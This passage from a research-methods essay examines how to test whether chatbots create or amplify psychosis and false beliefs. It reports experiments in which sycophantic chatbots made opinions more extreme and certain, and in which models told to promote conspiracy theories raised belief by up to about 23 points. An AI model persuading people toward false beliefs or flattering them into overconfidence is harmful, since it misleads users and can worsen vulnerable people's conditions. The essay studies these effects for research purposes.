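A dip can also be too shallow to notice. If the 30 people would have fallen ill at various times over the next five years, the count would fall by only half a case a month. Even the dip in the table would be uncertain in real data. A three-month count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17 either way by chance, so 270 is low but not remarkable. In a population ten times as large, a count of 2,700 instead of 3,000 would be very unlikely by chance, but it could still have another cause, such as news reports in March that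 made users more careful.

### Why rare harms are hard to detect

A region with 100 first episodes a month is already large. In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) combined studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 person-years (confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7), where a person-year is one person followed for one year. At that rate, 100 cases a month would require about 4.5 million adults.

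Almost no study could detect an effect as small as one extra case per 100,000 users a year, even though it would harm thousands of people worldwide. For a standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each group needs approximately

7.85 × (rate 1 + rate 2) / (rate 1 − rate 2)²

person-years. With rates of 27.6 and 26.6 per 100,000, this comes to about 42.5 million person-years of users and as many of non-users. Larger effects need far fewer.

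| Extra cases per 100,000 person-years | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 million |
| 5 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 500,000 |
| 26.6 (the risk doubles) | 89,000 |

If Perlis and colleagues had followed all 20,847 participants for a year, they would have expected five or six new cases of psychotic disorder. A study of that size could fail to detect a link between chatbots and psychosis even if chatbots doubled the risk.

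National health registers cover millions of people but don't record who uses chatbots. AI companies know who uses their products but not who later receives a diagnosis, so linking the two sets of records would help. A single small country would still have too few people. In Denmark, which has about 6 million, it would take about 14 years to detect one extra case per 100,000 if half the population used chatbots. Pooling countries is also difficult because the recorded rate depends on how each one counts cases. In the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed, rates of schizophrenia from population registers were about 2.5 times as high as those from studies of people's first contact with services.

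A huge sample would also not remove confounding. One extra case on top of 26.6 is a risk ratio of only 1.04, which has an E-value of about 1.24. A slight difference in sleep or cannabis use between users and non-users could produce that increase.

Studies of people at high risk can be much smaller. *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?* pooled four studies of people with early signs of depression, bipolar disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. These people developed psychotic disorders at a rate of 12.9 per 1,000 person-years, almost 50 times the general rate, though the confidence interval is wide (4.3 to 38.6). If chatbots raised the risk by half, a study of such people would need about 6,100 person-years in each group, compared with 295,000 in the general population. But everyone in the study would already have a disposition, so it could detect amplification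 and acceleration but not creation. Evidence that chatbots amplify psychosis may therefore arrive years before any evidence on whether they create it, even if they do both.

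## Randomized experiments on belief and judgment

Randomly assigning people to chatbots removes the confounding that weakens cohort studies. But researchers can study only outcomes mild enough to risk causing, such as how strongly people believe a conspiracy theory or how sure they are that they were right in an argument.

### Choosing participants, comparisons and dates

To separate amplification from creation, researchers have to recruit people at known levels of the disposition and randomize within each level. Suppose they ask 3,000 adults how likely it is that the government is hiding a cure for cancer, on a scale from 0 to 100. They pick 1,000 people from each of three ranges and randomly assign half of each group to a sycophantic chatbot and half to a neutral one. The table shows invented results as average changes in points.

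| Belief at the start | Neutral chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 40 to 60 | −2 | +6 | 8 |
| Above 70 | −3 | +2 | 5 |

The effect above 70 is amplification, and the small effect below 20 is creation. The largest effect is among undecided people, and whether it counts as amplification or creation depends on the cut-off the researchers set in advance.

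The comparison group determines which question the experiment answers:

- *No chat, or a chat about something unrelated,* shows whether discussing the topic with the chatbot changes belief at all.
- *A neutral chatbot* isolates the effect of agreement.
- *A critical chatbot* makes a sycophantic one look most harmful, because the difference between them includes whatever the criticism does.

Researchers can also instruct a chatbot to persuade. This shows what the chatbot can do, which may be very different from what it does in normal use.

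To test whether the effect varies with the starting level, researchers can fit the equation

later belief = *a* + *b* × chatbot + *c* × earlier belief + *d* × chatbot × earlier belief,

where "chatbot" is 1 for people who got the chatbot under test and 0 for the others. For someone who starts at *x*, the effect is *b* + *dx*. If *d* is zero, the effect is the same at every level. This test needs a large sample. If half of the participants have the disposition, detecting a difference between the halves as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect.

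Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran two such experiments with people who already held conspiratorial views. The first, with 472 people, concerned the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second, with 1,042, concerned the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot tried to talk participants out of their theories, and their belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group that chatted about something unrelated. In the Trump experiment, *d* was 0.04 and not significant. In the Kirk experiment it was −0.155, so the chat lowered belief by about 6 points more for someone who started at 90 than for someone who started at 50.

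Researchers should measure belief right after the chat and again weeks later, since a new opinion may fade as soon as the chat ends.

### Ceiling effects

A person who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points, however persuasive the chatbot is, while someone who starts at 50 can rise by 50. A study that reports average changes in points can therefore miss amplification among the people most committed to a belief.

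The problem remains even if nobody reaches the top of the scale. Suppose a chatbot's argument multiplies everyone's odds of believing a theory by 2.1.

| Belief before | Belief after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 50% | 68% | 18 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

All three people responded equally to the same argument, but measured in percentage points, the undecided person seems more than three times as easy to influence as the others. The person who moved from 90% to 95% also has half as much doubt left, which could matter if doubt keeps them from acting.

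The same thing happens at the bottom of a scale. In the Kirk experiment, average support for political violence was about 12 out of 100 in the control group. The debunking chat did not reduce it, perhaps because it was already so low. A floor could also help explain why the chat had less effect on people who started with weaker conspiracy beliefs.

One remedy is to recruit people from the middle of the scale, but that excludes people with a strong disposition or none. Another is to also measure outcomes with a higher maximum, such as how many hours a week a person spends on the theory or how much money they would bet on it.

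### A chatbot told to promote conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and the average rating in the first experiment was 55. They then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. The median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, depending on the experiment.

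| Chatbot | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was instructed to promote, so belief fell by 14.0 points. The other models were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them.

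Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. In 15% of these conversations, the chatbot failed to argue for the theory, often because the facts led it to argue against it. In the rest, it still persuaded people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

After the final rating, participants whose chatbot had promoted a theory learned that it might have used false information. In a second conversation, a chatbot then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant put the chance that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour at 49% initially, 99% after the first conversation and 10% after the correction. A rating that changes this much twice in a few minutes may not measure a settled belief.

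These experiments show that a chatbot can push undecided people towards a false belief. They do not show what it would do to people who are already certain, which would test amplification, or to people who have never thought about chemtrails, which would test creation. A person at 55 has already taken an interest in the theory and finds it more likely than not, but a rise to 69 could still move them from wondering about it to believing it.

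Costello and colleagues also included no group without a persuasive chat, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked to a chatbot about something else. Without such a group, randomization establishes only the difference of about 26 points between the two instructions. The split into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. If thinking about the theory for five minutes had itself raised belief by 2 points, promotion would account for a rise of 11.6 and debunking for a fall of 14.1.

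Large changes were more common with debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The researchers think the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But the average starting belief was 55, so there were probably more people above 60, who couldn't rise by 40 points, than below 40, who couldn't fall by 40. This may explain part of the difference.

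The estimated difference between the two instructions was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Age and political views made no reliable difference.

### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied chatbot use that was closer to everyday advice than to defending a conspiracy theory. About 1,500 Americans each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or judging an economic policy. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with a baseline chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, or a chat with a more sycophantic version that tried to make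 them confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes.

The outcome was the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. For example, when sharing $3 with a stranger, some people leaned towards giving little or nothing and others towards giving a lot. If a chatbot amplifies these leanings, the gap between what the two groups give should grow.

| | Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Gap in choices, in standard deviations |
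|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Baseline chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic by every measure the researchers used, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without any chat. Sycophancy pushed people towards their initial leanings, since the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the baseline one. Something else in the conversations had an opposite effect that was at least as large.

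Conlon and Schwardmann think it was information. More than a third of the baseline chatbot's points went against the user's leaning, and some of these were probably new to the user. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

The gap could also have narrowed because the chats made choices more random. When someone's choice is already near the end of a scale, random changes mostly move it towards the middle, which would narrow the gap without any learning. This effect was hard to avoid in the three tasks that had only two options. When the researchers replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' ratings of their own certainty, the estimated narrowing shrank to 0.13 standard deviations. Randomness would not explain the smaller errors, though, so the moderating effect is probably real but may be smaller than the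 headline figure.

Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% wrongly expected the sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. The result is also a reason for caution about the tests with simulated users. Counting flattering or one-sided replies would have suggested amplification, even though people's choices became more moderate.

But participants in this experiment had little reason to defend their leanings, which were opinions they had formed minutes earlier after reading a task. A man who has believed for months that his neighbours are watching him has much more invested in his belief and may treat a counterargument as part of the plot.

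### Experiments in which sycophancy did harm

Three other studies appear to contradict this result. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed gun control with standard GPT-4o, a version that validated their views, or one that challenged them, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. They rated their opinion and certainty before and after the conversation. Later experiments added other models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

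Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. This is amplification of political views, since the participants' own views determined the direction. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, which shifted only when the models were instructed to agree or disagree.

In the third experiment, some of the sycophantic chatbots supplied facts that supported the user's opinion, while others only praised it. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in the extremity and certainty of users' opinions, and the praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

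In the most realistic experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a 7-point scale, those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about 1.0 point more "in the right" and 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger, up to 2.1 and 1.3 points, when participants only imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel.

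Demographic traits, personality and attitudes to AI explained little of the variation, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that almost anyone could be susceptible. That may be true of quarrels, but none of these traits measures psychosis or suicide risk. The effect could still be far larger in someone with early symptoms of mania, even if it doesn't depend on agreeableness.

In Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. People often guess a narrower rule, such as "each number is 2 more than the last". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and confidence in it, and a chatbot gave them another sequence that followed the true rule.

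| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Standard GPT-5.1, with no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A calculation shows why confirming examples mislead even a careful thinker. Suppose the broad rule allows 1,000 sequences of even numbers, and the narrow rule allows only the 20 of them that go up in steps of 2. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, the chance of it showing 8, 10, 12 would be 1 in 20 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. Seeing that sequence would multiply the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 50, and someone who had thought both rules equally likely would become 98% sure of the narrow rule, which is wrong.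 But if the chatbot chose the sequence to fit the participant's guess, it would show the same sequence under either rule, so the odds should not change. Like the simulated user in the model by Chandra and colleagues, the participant errs only in treating the examples as a random sample.

The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot. It shows that standard GPT-5.1 was a worse source of examples than a random list, but people given only the sequence 2, 4, 6 might have done just as badly. Dropout also differed between the groups. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of the people who got random sequences and 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the comparison of confidence is less reliable.

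### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could have been summarized in three ways: the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap compared with the baseline chatbot, the more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect compared with no chat, or the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap compared with no chat.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 on being in the right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. If people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 5.0, then flattery raised the rating by only 0.2 points and criticism lowered it by 0.8. The experiment doesn't show whether flattery or criticism caused most of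 the difference.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) shows how much a neutral comparison group can matter. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were in a group without one. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. In a separate experiment on conflicts, 1,099 people had a single conversation with a chatbot, and those who talked to a sycophantic one did not blame the other person in the conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one. Blame differs somewhat from feeling in the right, but the result suggests that criticism explains a good part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

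| Study | Chatbot | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Baseline | No chat | Gap in choices | 0.22 standard deviations narrower |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | No chat | Gap in choices | No clear difference |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic | Disapproving chatbot | Feeling in the right | 1.0 of 7 points higher |
| Batista and Griffiths | Standard | Random examples | Finding the rule | 5.9% against 29.5% |
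| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic | Neutral chatbot | Certainty | No clear difference |

The experiments also measure different outcomes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot moderated people's choices but also made them 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well. If the researchers had measured only certainty, they might have concluded that the chatbot makes people overconfident, even though people's answers had also improved.

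The task probably matters as well. A chatbot can give someone new information about an investment, but in a quarrel its only information about the other person comes from the user, so it has few facts with which to correct the user's account. Suspicions about a mother or a neighbour are more like quarrels in this respect.

Despite these differences, several of the experiments suggest that the information a chatbot presents changes minds more than its tone does. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts influenced opinions more than praise did. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting points predicted changes in choices better than agreement did, and that flattery predicted them worst. A chatbot that Batista and Griffiths had told to be enthusiastic, without any instruction about examples, did not leave people worse at finding the rule than the standard one did (11.8%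 found it). Developers who only made a chatbot's tone less gushing might therefore leave most of its influence on beliefs in place.

### The distance from a belief rating to an illness

The researchers did not report that anyone became delusional in these experiments, but the experiments probably would not have revealed a rare effect. About 2,000 people in the conspiracy experiments talked to a chatbot instructed to promote a conspiracy theory. If such a conversation triggered a delusion in 1 person in 10,000, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no cases.

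The exposure was also far shorter than in the reported cases, where people talked to chatbots for weeks or months. Most of the experiments involved a single conversation of a few minutes. The three-week study came closest, with 12 sessions, but its chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. In that study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others. The effects were no larger for people who started with weaker social ties. About 16% of participants with a chatbot did not complete all the sessions, and someone who became unwell could easily have been among them.

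Belief ratings also don't measure behaviour, which matters because delusions can be dangerous when people act on them. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the proportion of participants willing to share a post in favour of the theory rose by only 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People may believe something privately and still be too cautious to repeat it.

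Ethical rules explain some of these gaps. The consent form in the conspiracy experiments warned that information might be inaccurate, so participants may have been more guarded than ordinary users. Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory received a correction before leaving. This was right, but it means nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted. In the study on quarrels, researchers deliberately asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, according to its 2025 preprint.

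Researchers can follow up with participants more easily when the chatbot is supposed to help. One to two months after the debunking chats about Trump and Kirk, Costello, Rabb and their colleagues asked participants about new events. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk chat made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, though it slightly lowered conspiracy belief in general. These results suggest that a short conversation can sometimes have a lasting effect, but they only show this for chats that weaken a disposition. A false belief that a chatbot has strengthened might last longer or fade sooner.

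### Randomizing protection instead of risk

Many people with a history of psychosis already use chatbots, and researchers can randomly give some of them a safer version. Nobody faces more risk than they already did, and researchers can compare the groups to measure how much harm the safer version prevents.

In an invented example, 40,000 people who already use a chatbot agree to take part, and half get a less sycophantic version. Everyone fills in a questionnaire about paranoid ideas at the start. Six months later, the researchers count the people whose scores have risen sharply.

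| Score at the start | Ordinary version | Less sycophantic version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off (2,000 people per version) | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Below the cut-off (18,000 people per version) | 90 | 72 | 18 |

The first row is evidence that the ordinary version's sycophancy amplifies paranoia, since a difference of 30 would be unlikely by chance. The second row points to creation, but a difference of 18 could easily be due to chance, even with 36,000 people. As in cohort studies, amplification is easier to detect than creation.

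The choice of protective feature affects what such a trial can show. If the safer version differs only in being less sycophantic, any benefit must come from removing sycophancy. If it also refers users to a therapist and they improve, the therapist may have helped with an illness that the chatbot neither caused nor worsened. Limits on late-night use would test the effect of lost sleep, and an instruction to make only accurate claims would test the effect of false information. Researchers could compare several such features to find out which part of the exposure causes the harm.

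This kind of trial still needs safeguards. Researchers would have to watch for people in crisis in both groups and help them, which would make the ordinary version safer than it is in normal use and shrink the difference between the groups. They would also have to stop the trial once the protective feature clearly worked, because they could no longer justify withholding it. And since everyone in the trial uses some version of the chatbot, it would measure the effect of one feature, but not how participants would have fared without a chatbot.

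## Separating the effect of a chatbot from the choice to use it

An ordinary experiment assigns some people to a chatbot they would never have used by choice. The average effect therefore includes reactions that would not occur outside the experiment.

Ignoring choice can mislead in both directions. Suppose a companion chatbot makes half of the population 4 points more paranoid and the other half 4 points less, and only the people it harms want to use it. An experiment that ignores choice would show an average effect of zero, even though every actual user becomes more paranoid. If only the people it calms want to use it, the same experiment would miss the benefit to users. In everyday decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people seek AI advice more in the tasks where it polarizes them more, but nobody knows whether this holds for people drawn to companion chatbots.

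Experiments that let everyone choose whether to use a chatbot, and then compare users with non-users, have the same selection bias that cohort studies struggle to adjust for. Some experiments therefore combine assignment with choice.

### Adding a group that chooses

The idea comes from medicine. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems*, a 2023 paper, traces the "doubly randomized preference trial" back to 1989. Such a trial randomly assigns people to one treatment, to another, or to a group that chooses between them. Also in 1989, Brewin and Bradley proposed a different design, which randomizes only people without a preference and gives everyone else the treatment they want. That respects patients' wishes, but in a study of chatbots, the randomization would leave out the people who most want to use one.

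Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, argued for including a free-choice group in social science experiments. For a chatbot, researchers would randomly assign people to no chat, a chat or a free choice between the two. The share of the free-choice group who choose to chat is *p*. Because assignment is random, about the same share of each of the other groups are also "choosers", meaning people who would chat if given the choice.

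The free-choice group differs from the no-chat group only in that its choosers chat, so

free-choice mean − no-chat mean = *p* × effect among choosers.

The chat group differs from the free-choice group only in that the rest chat as well, so

chat mean − free-choice mean = (1 − *p*) × effect among the rest.

Dividing by the shares gives the two estimates:

effect among choosers = (free-choice mean − no-chat mean) / *p*
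effect among the rest = (chat mean − free-choice mean) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose people average 40 on a 100-point paranoia scale when assigned not to chat, 46 when assigned to chat and 41 when allowed to choose, and half of those allowed to choose do chat. Chatting then raises scores by (41 − 40) / 0.5 = 2 points among people who would choose it and by (46 − 41) / 0.5 = 10 points among the rest. An ordinary experiment, which compares only the two assigned groups, would show an effect of 6 points, three times the effect on people who would actually use the chatbot.

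The free-choice group also shows how much of the difference between users and non-users is due to selection. Suppose the members who choose the chatbot average 52 and the others average 30. We can then calculate the remaining values in this table.

| Average score | Choosers | The rest | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Chat | 52 | 40 | 46 |
| Free choice | 52 | 30 | 41 |

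Users score 22 points higher than non-users, but 20 of those points were there without the chat.

The direct comparison can even show an effect in the wrong direction. The software described in CRAN's *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments* comes with Gaines and Kuklinski's own data, which include 233 Democrats who rated the Republican politician John McCain. In the free-choice group, those who chose the treatment rated McCain 2.3 points higher than those who declined it. But the treatment was estimated to lower ratings by 10.0 points among choosers and raise them by 1.0 point among the rest. None of these figures is significantly different from zero. The standard error was 9.7 points for the effect among choosers, compared with 4.7 for the average effect.

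### The cost of having few choosers

Estimates for choosers are imprecise because dividing by *p* magnifies random error as well as the effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, detecting the 2-point effect in the example would take about 6,300 people in each of the no-chat and free-choice groups. If only 5% of people chose to chat, the same effect would move the free-choice mean by 0.1 points, and each group would need about 630,000 people.

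*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a hospital trial that randomly offered patients a chatbot before their consultation. Patients chose whether to use it, and did so before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). The control group had no access. The effect among users is estimated by dividing the effect of the offer by 0.171, which multiplies both the effect and its standard error by 5.8. Younger, male and employed patients and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot, so the estimate describes a group that doesn't represent all patients.

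### Partisan news

Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used a free-choice group to study partisan television. They assigned half their participants to liberal, conservative or entertainment content and let the other half choose among the same three options. The calculation above fails with three options, because the free-choice average mixes the effects of two kinds of partisan content on different people. Arceneaux and Johnson did not ask both halves what they preferred, so they could not tell how conservative content affected the people who would have chosen it.

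In *Persuading the Enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) addressed this by asking all 7,298 participants early in the survey which of three news sources they would choose. After some unrelated tasks, half picked an article and the other half got one at random. The Fox News article opposed legalizing marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it, and the Food Network article was about grocery shopping. Participants then answered ten questions about drug policy, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

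In the free-choice half, people who preferred and read Fox News scored 0.16 higher than people who preferred and read MSNBC. In the randomized half, reading the Fox News article instead of the MSNBC one raised scores by 0.04 among people who preferred entertainment, by 0.035 among those who preferred Fox News, and by a non-significant 0.018 among those who preferred MSNBC. The gap between the two partisan audiences would therefore have been about 0.125 if everyone had read the MSNBC article, and about 0.14 if everyone had read the Fox News article. Most of the gap existed before the experiment, but an experiment with one article can't rule out that years of partisan news helped produce it.

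De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues emphasize that people who would normally avoid partisan news are the most open to persuasion, but the estimates of 0.04 and 0.035 are too close to support a ranking. Based on these estimates, partisan news seems able to influence both people who seek it out and people who come across it by accident. Reading the other side's article would also have narrowed the gap between the two partisan audiences from 0.16 to about 0.10.

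These estimates depend on people knowing what they would choose. In the free-choice half, 16% to 19% of each preference group picked a different article from the one they had named. If the opinions of people who *say* they prefer a source differ even slightly from those of people who *pick* it, the effects on opinion may no longer be distinguishable from zero. For people who preferred entertainment, a difference of 0.01 on the scale is enough.

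### When being assigned changes the response

The calculation assumes that people respond the same way to chatting, or to going without, whether they chose it or were assigned to it. Disappointment at being refused a chatbot could make this assumption false. In the invented example, choosers in the no-chat group average 50. If disappointment raised their scores by 2 points, the no-chat mean would be 41, the same as the free-choice mean, and the results would no longer show the harm among choosers.

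Researchers who ask for preferences first can partly check whether being assigned an option, instead of choosing it, changes its effect. They can compare people who picked the option with people who wanted it and got it by chance. In the news experiment, these two groups had similar average opinions. But someone who has to give up an AI companion for a month has much more reason to be upset than someone who spends a few minutes reading an unwanted article.

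In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to companionship. People recalled an emotional experience, chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people. Among those who had chosen the AI, people assigned to it rated the conversation as more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than people assigned to a human did. Among those who had chosen a human, people assigned to the AI found the conversation more satisfying but not significantly more empathic or enjoyable.

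A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies. Disappointment doesn't seem to explain it, because people assigned to a human gave similar ratings whichever partner they had asked for. A trial that ignored preferences would have averaged over people who responded differently to much the same replies.

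### The four-week chatbot trial

In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They asked everyone to chat for about five minutes a day but let them continue as long as they liked. At the end, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

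The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, whichever condition they were assigned. The MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the design can't show whether factors such as how long people used the chatbot caused these outcomes.

Selection would produce this pattern. If lonely people chat longer, heavy users will be lonelier in every condition, even if the chatbot does nothing. The researchers adjusted for starting loneliness, but a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Suppose heavy users started out 0.5 points lonelier than light users on a scale from 1 to 4, and 20% of the variation in starting scores within each group was measurement error. After the adjustment, heavy users would still look 0.1 points lonelier at the end, even if chatting had no effect.

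But the pattern doesn't rule out harm from heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so if long sessions were equally harmful by text and by voice, the conditions would show no difference. Few participants used it nearly as much as the people in the reported cases of delusion. The average was about 5 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The trial also can't show whether the chatbot caused the slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks, because no group went without one.

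An early summary by the MIT Media Lab links personal conversations to more loneliness and less emotional dependence "at moderate usage levels". But comparing only people with similar usage weakens the randomization, because the assigned topic may have influenced how long people chatted. Someone who spends ten minutes on an assigned topic they find dull may differ from someone who talks about their own life for the same time.

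To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomize how much people use a chatbot. For example, they could take people who already chat for two hours a day and limit a random half of them to 10 minutes.

### Preferences that change with use

Shi and colleagues also analysed the four-week trial and found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. If so, wanting to use a chatbot is partly an effect of having used one, and researchers have to measure both preferences and dispositions before the first chat.

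Their short experiments support this less clearly. After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. But judging by the group sizes, 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI beforehand. So most of the gap came from people becoming more willing to talk to a human after doing so, although the questions before and after were not identical.

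### A trial of companion chatbots

Researchers could apply these designs to companion chatbots as follows:

1. Recruit people who have never used a companion, and measure the disposition of interest, such as paranoia.
2. In a separate survey some days later, ask whether they would like to use one.
3. Within each level of disposition, randomly assign people to no companion, a companion or a free choice.
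4. Record how much they use it, and measure paranoia and preference again after several months.

The first two steps have to be separate because researchers can't reliably infer a person's preference from their disposition. In the free-choice half of the news experiment, 24% of Democrats picked Fox News. Likewise, many lonely people may have no interest in an artificial friend, and some sociable people may be curious about one. Some participants may also exaggerate their interest in the hope of getting a companion, so researchers could explain that their answers won't affect the assignment.

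The table shows invented results on a 100-point paranoia scale.

| | High disposition | Low disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose a companion | 60% | 20% |
| Mean with no companion | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Mean with an assigned companion | 56.0 | 23.4 |
| Mean with a free choice | 54.8 | 20.2 |
| Effect among choosers | 8 | 1 |
| Effect among the rest | 3 | 4 |

The first row shows selection, since people with a high disposition are three times as likely to choose a companion. An experiment without a free-choice group would find an effect of 6 points among people with a high disposition and 3.4 among people with a low one, which would look like strong amplification and considerable creation. Among people who would choose to use a companion, the effect is 8 points for those with a high disposition and 1 point for those with a low one. Creation is possible here, but mostly among people who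 don't want the product.

The group without a companion should be free to do whatever they would otherwise have done with the time. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that this is the correct comparison for learning how chatbots affect individuals and society. Some members of that group will use another chatbot anyway. If 50% of the free-choice group and 20% of the group assigned to go without use one, researchers should divide the difference in average outcomes between the groups by 0.3 instead of 0.5. The result then applies only to people whose use depended on the assignment, which may leave out the most determined users.

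Sorting people into those who choose a companion and those who don't also hides differences in how much they want one. Someone who tries a companion on a dull evening may react differently from someone who would give up sleep for it. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, proposes a design for studying political messages that estimates how their effect changes with a person's inclination to engage. A similar design for companions could show whether the keenest users are also the most vulnerable.

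Assigning a companion chatbot to someone with a history of psychosis who doesn't want one would be hard to justify. Researchers can leave out the group assigned a companion and still estimate the effect on people who would choose one, because that estimate needs only the free-choice group and the group without a companion. But they would then learn nothing about the effect on people who would not choose one, which matters when a company builds a chatbot into a messaging app that millions of people already use.

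## Attributing a single case

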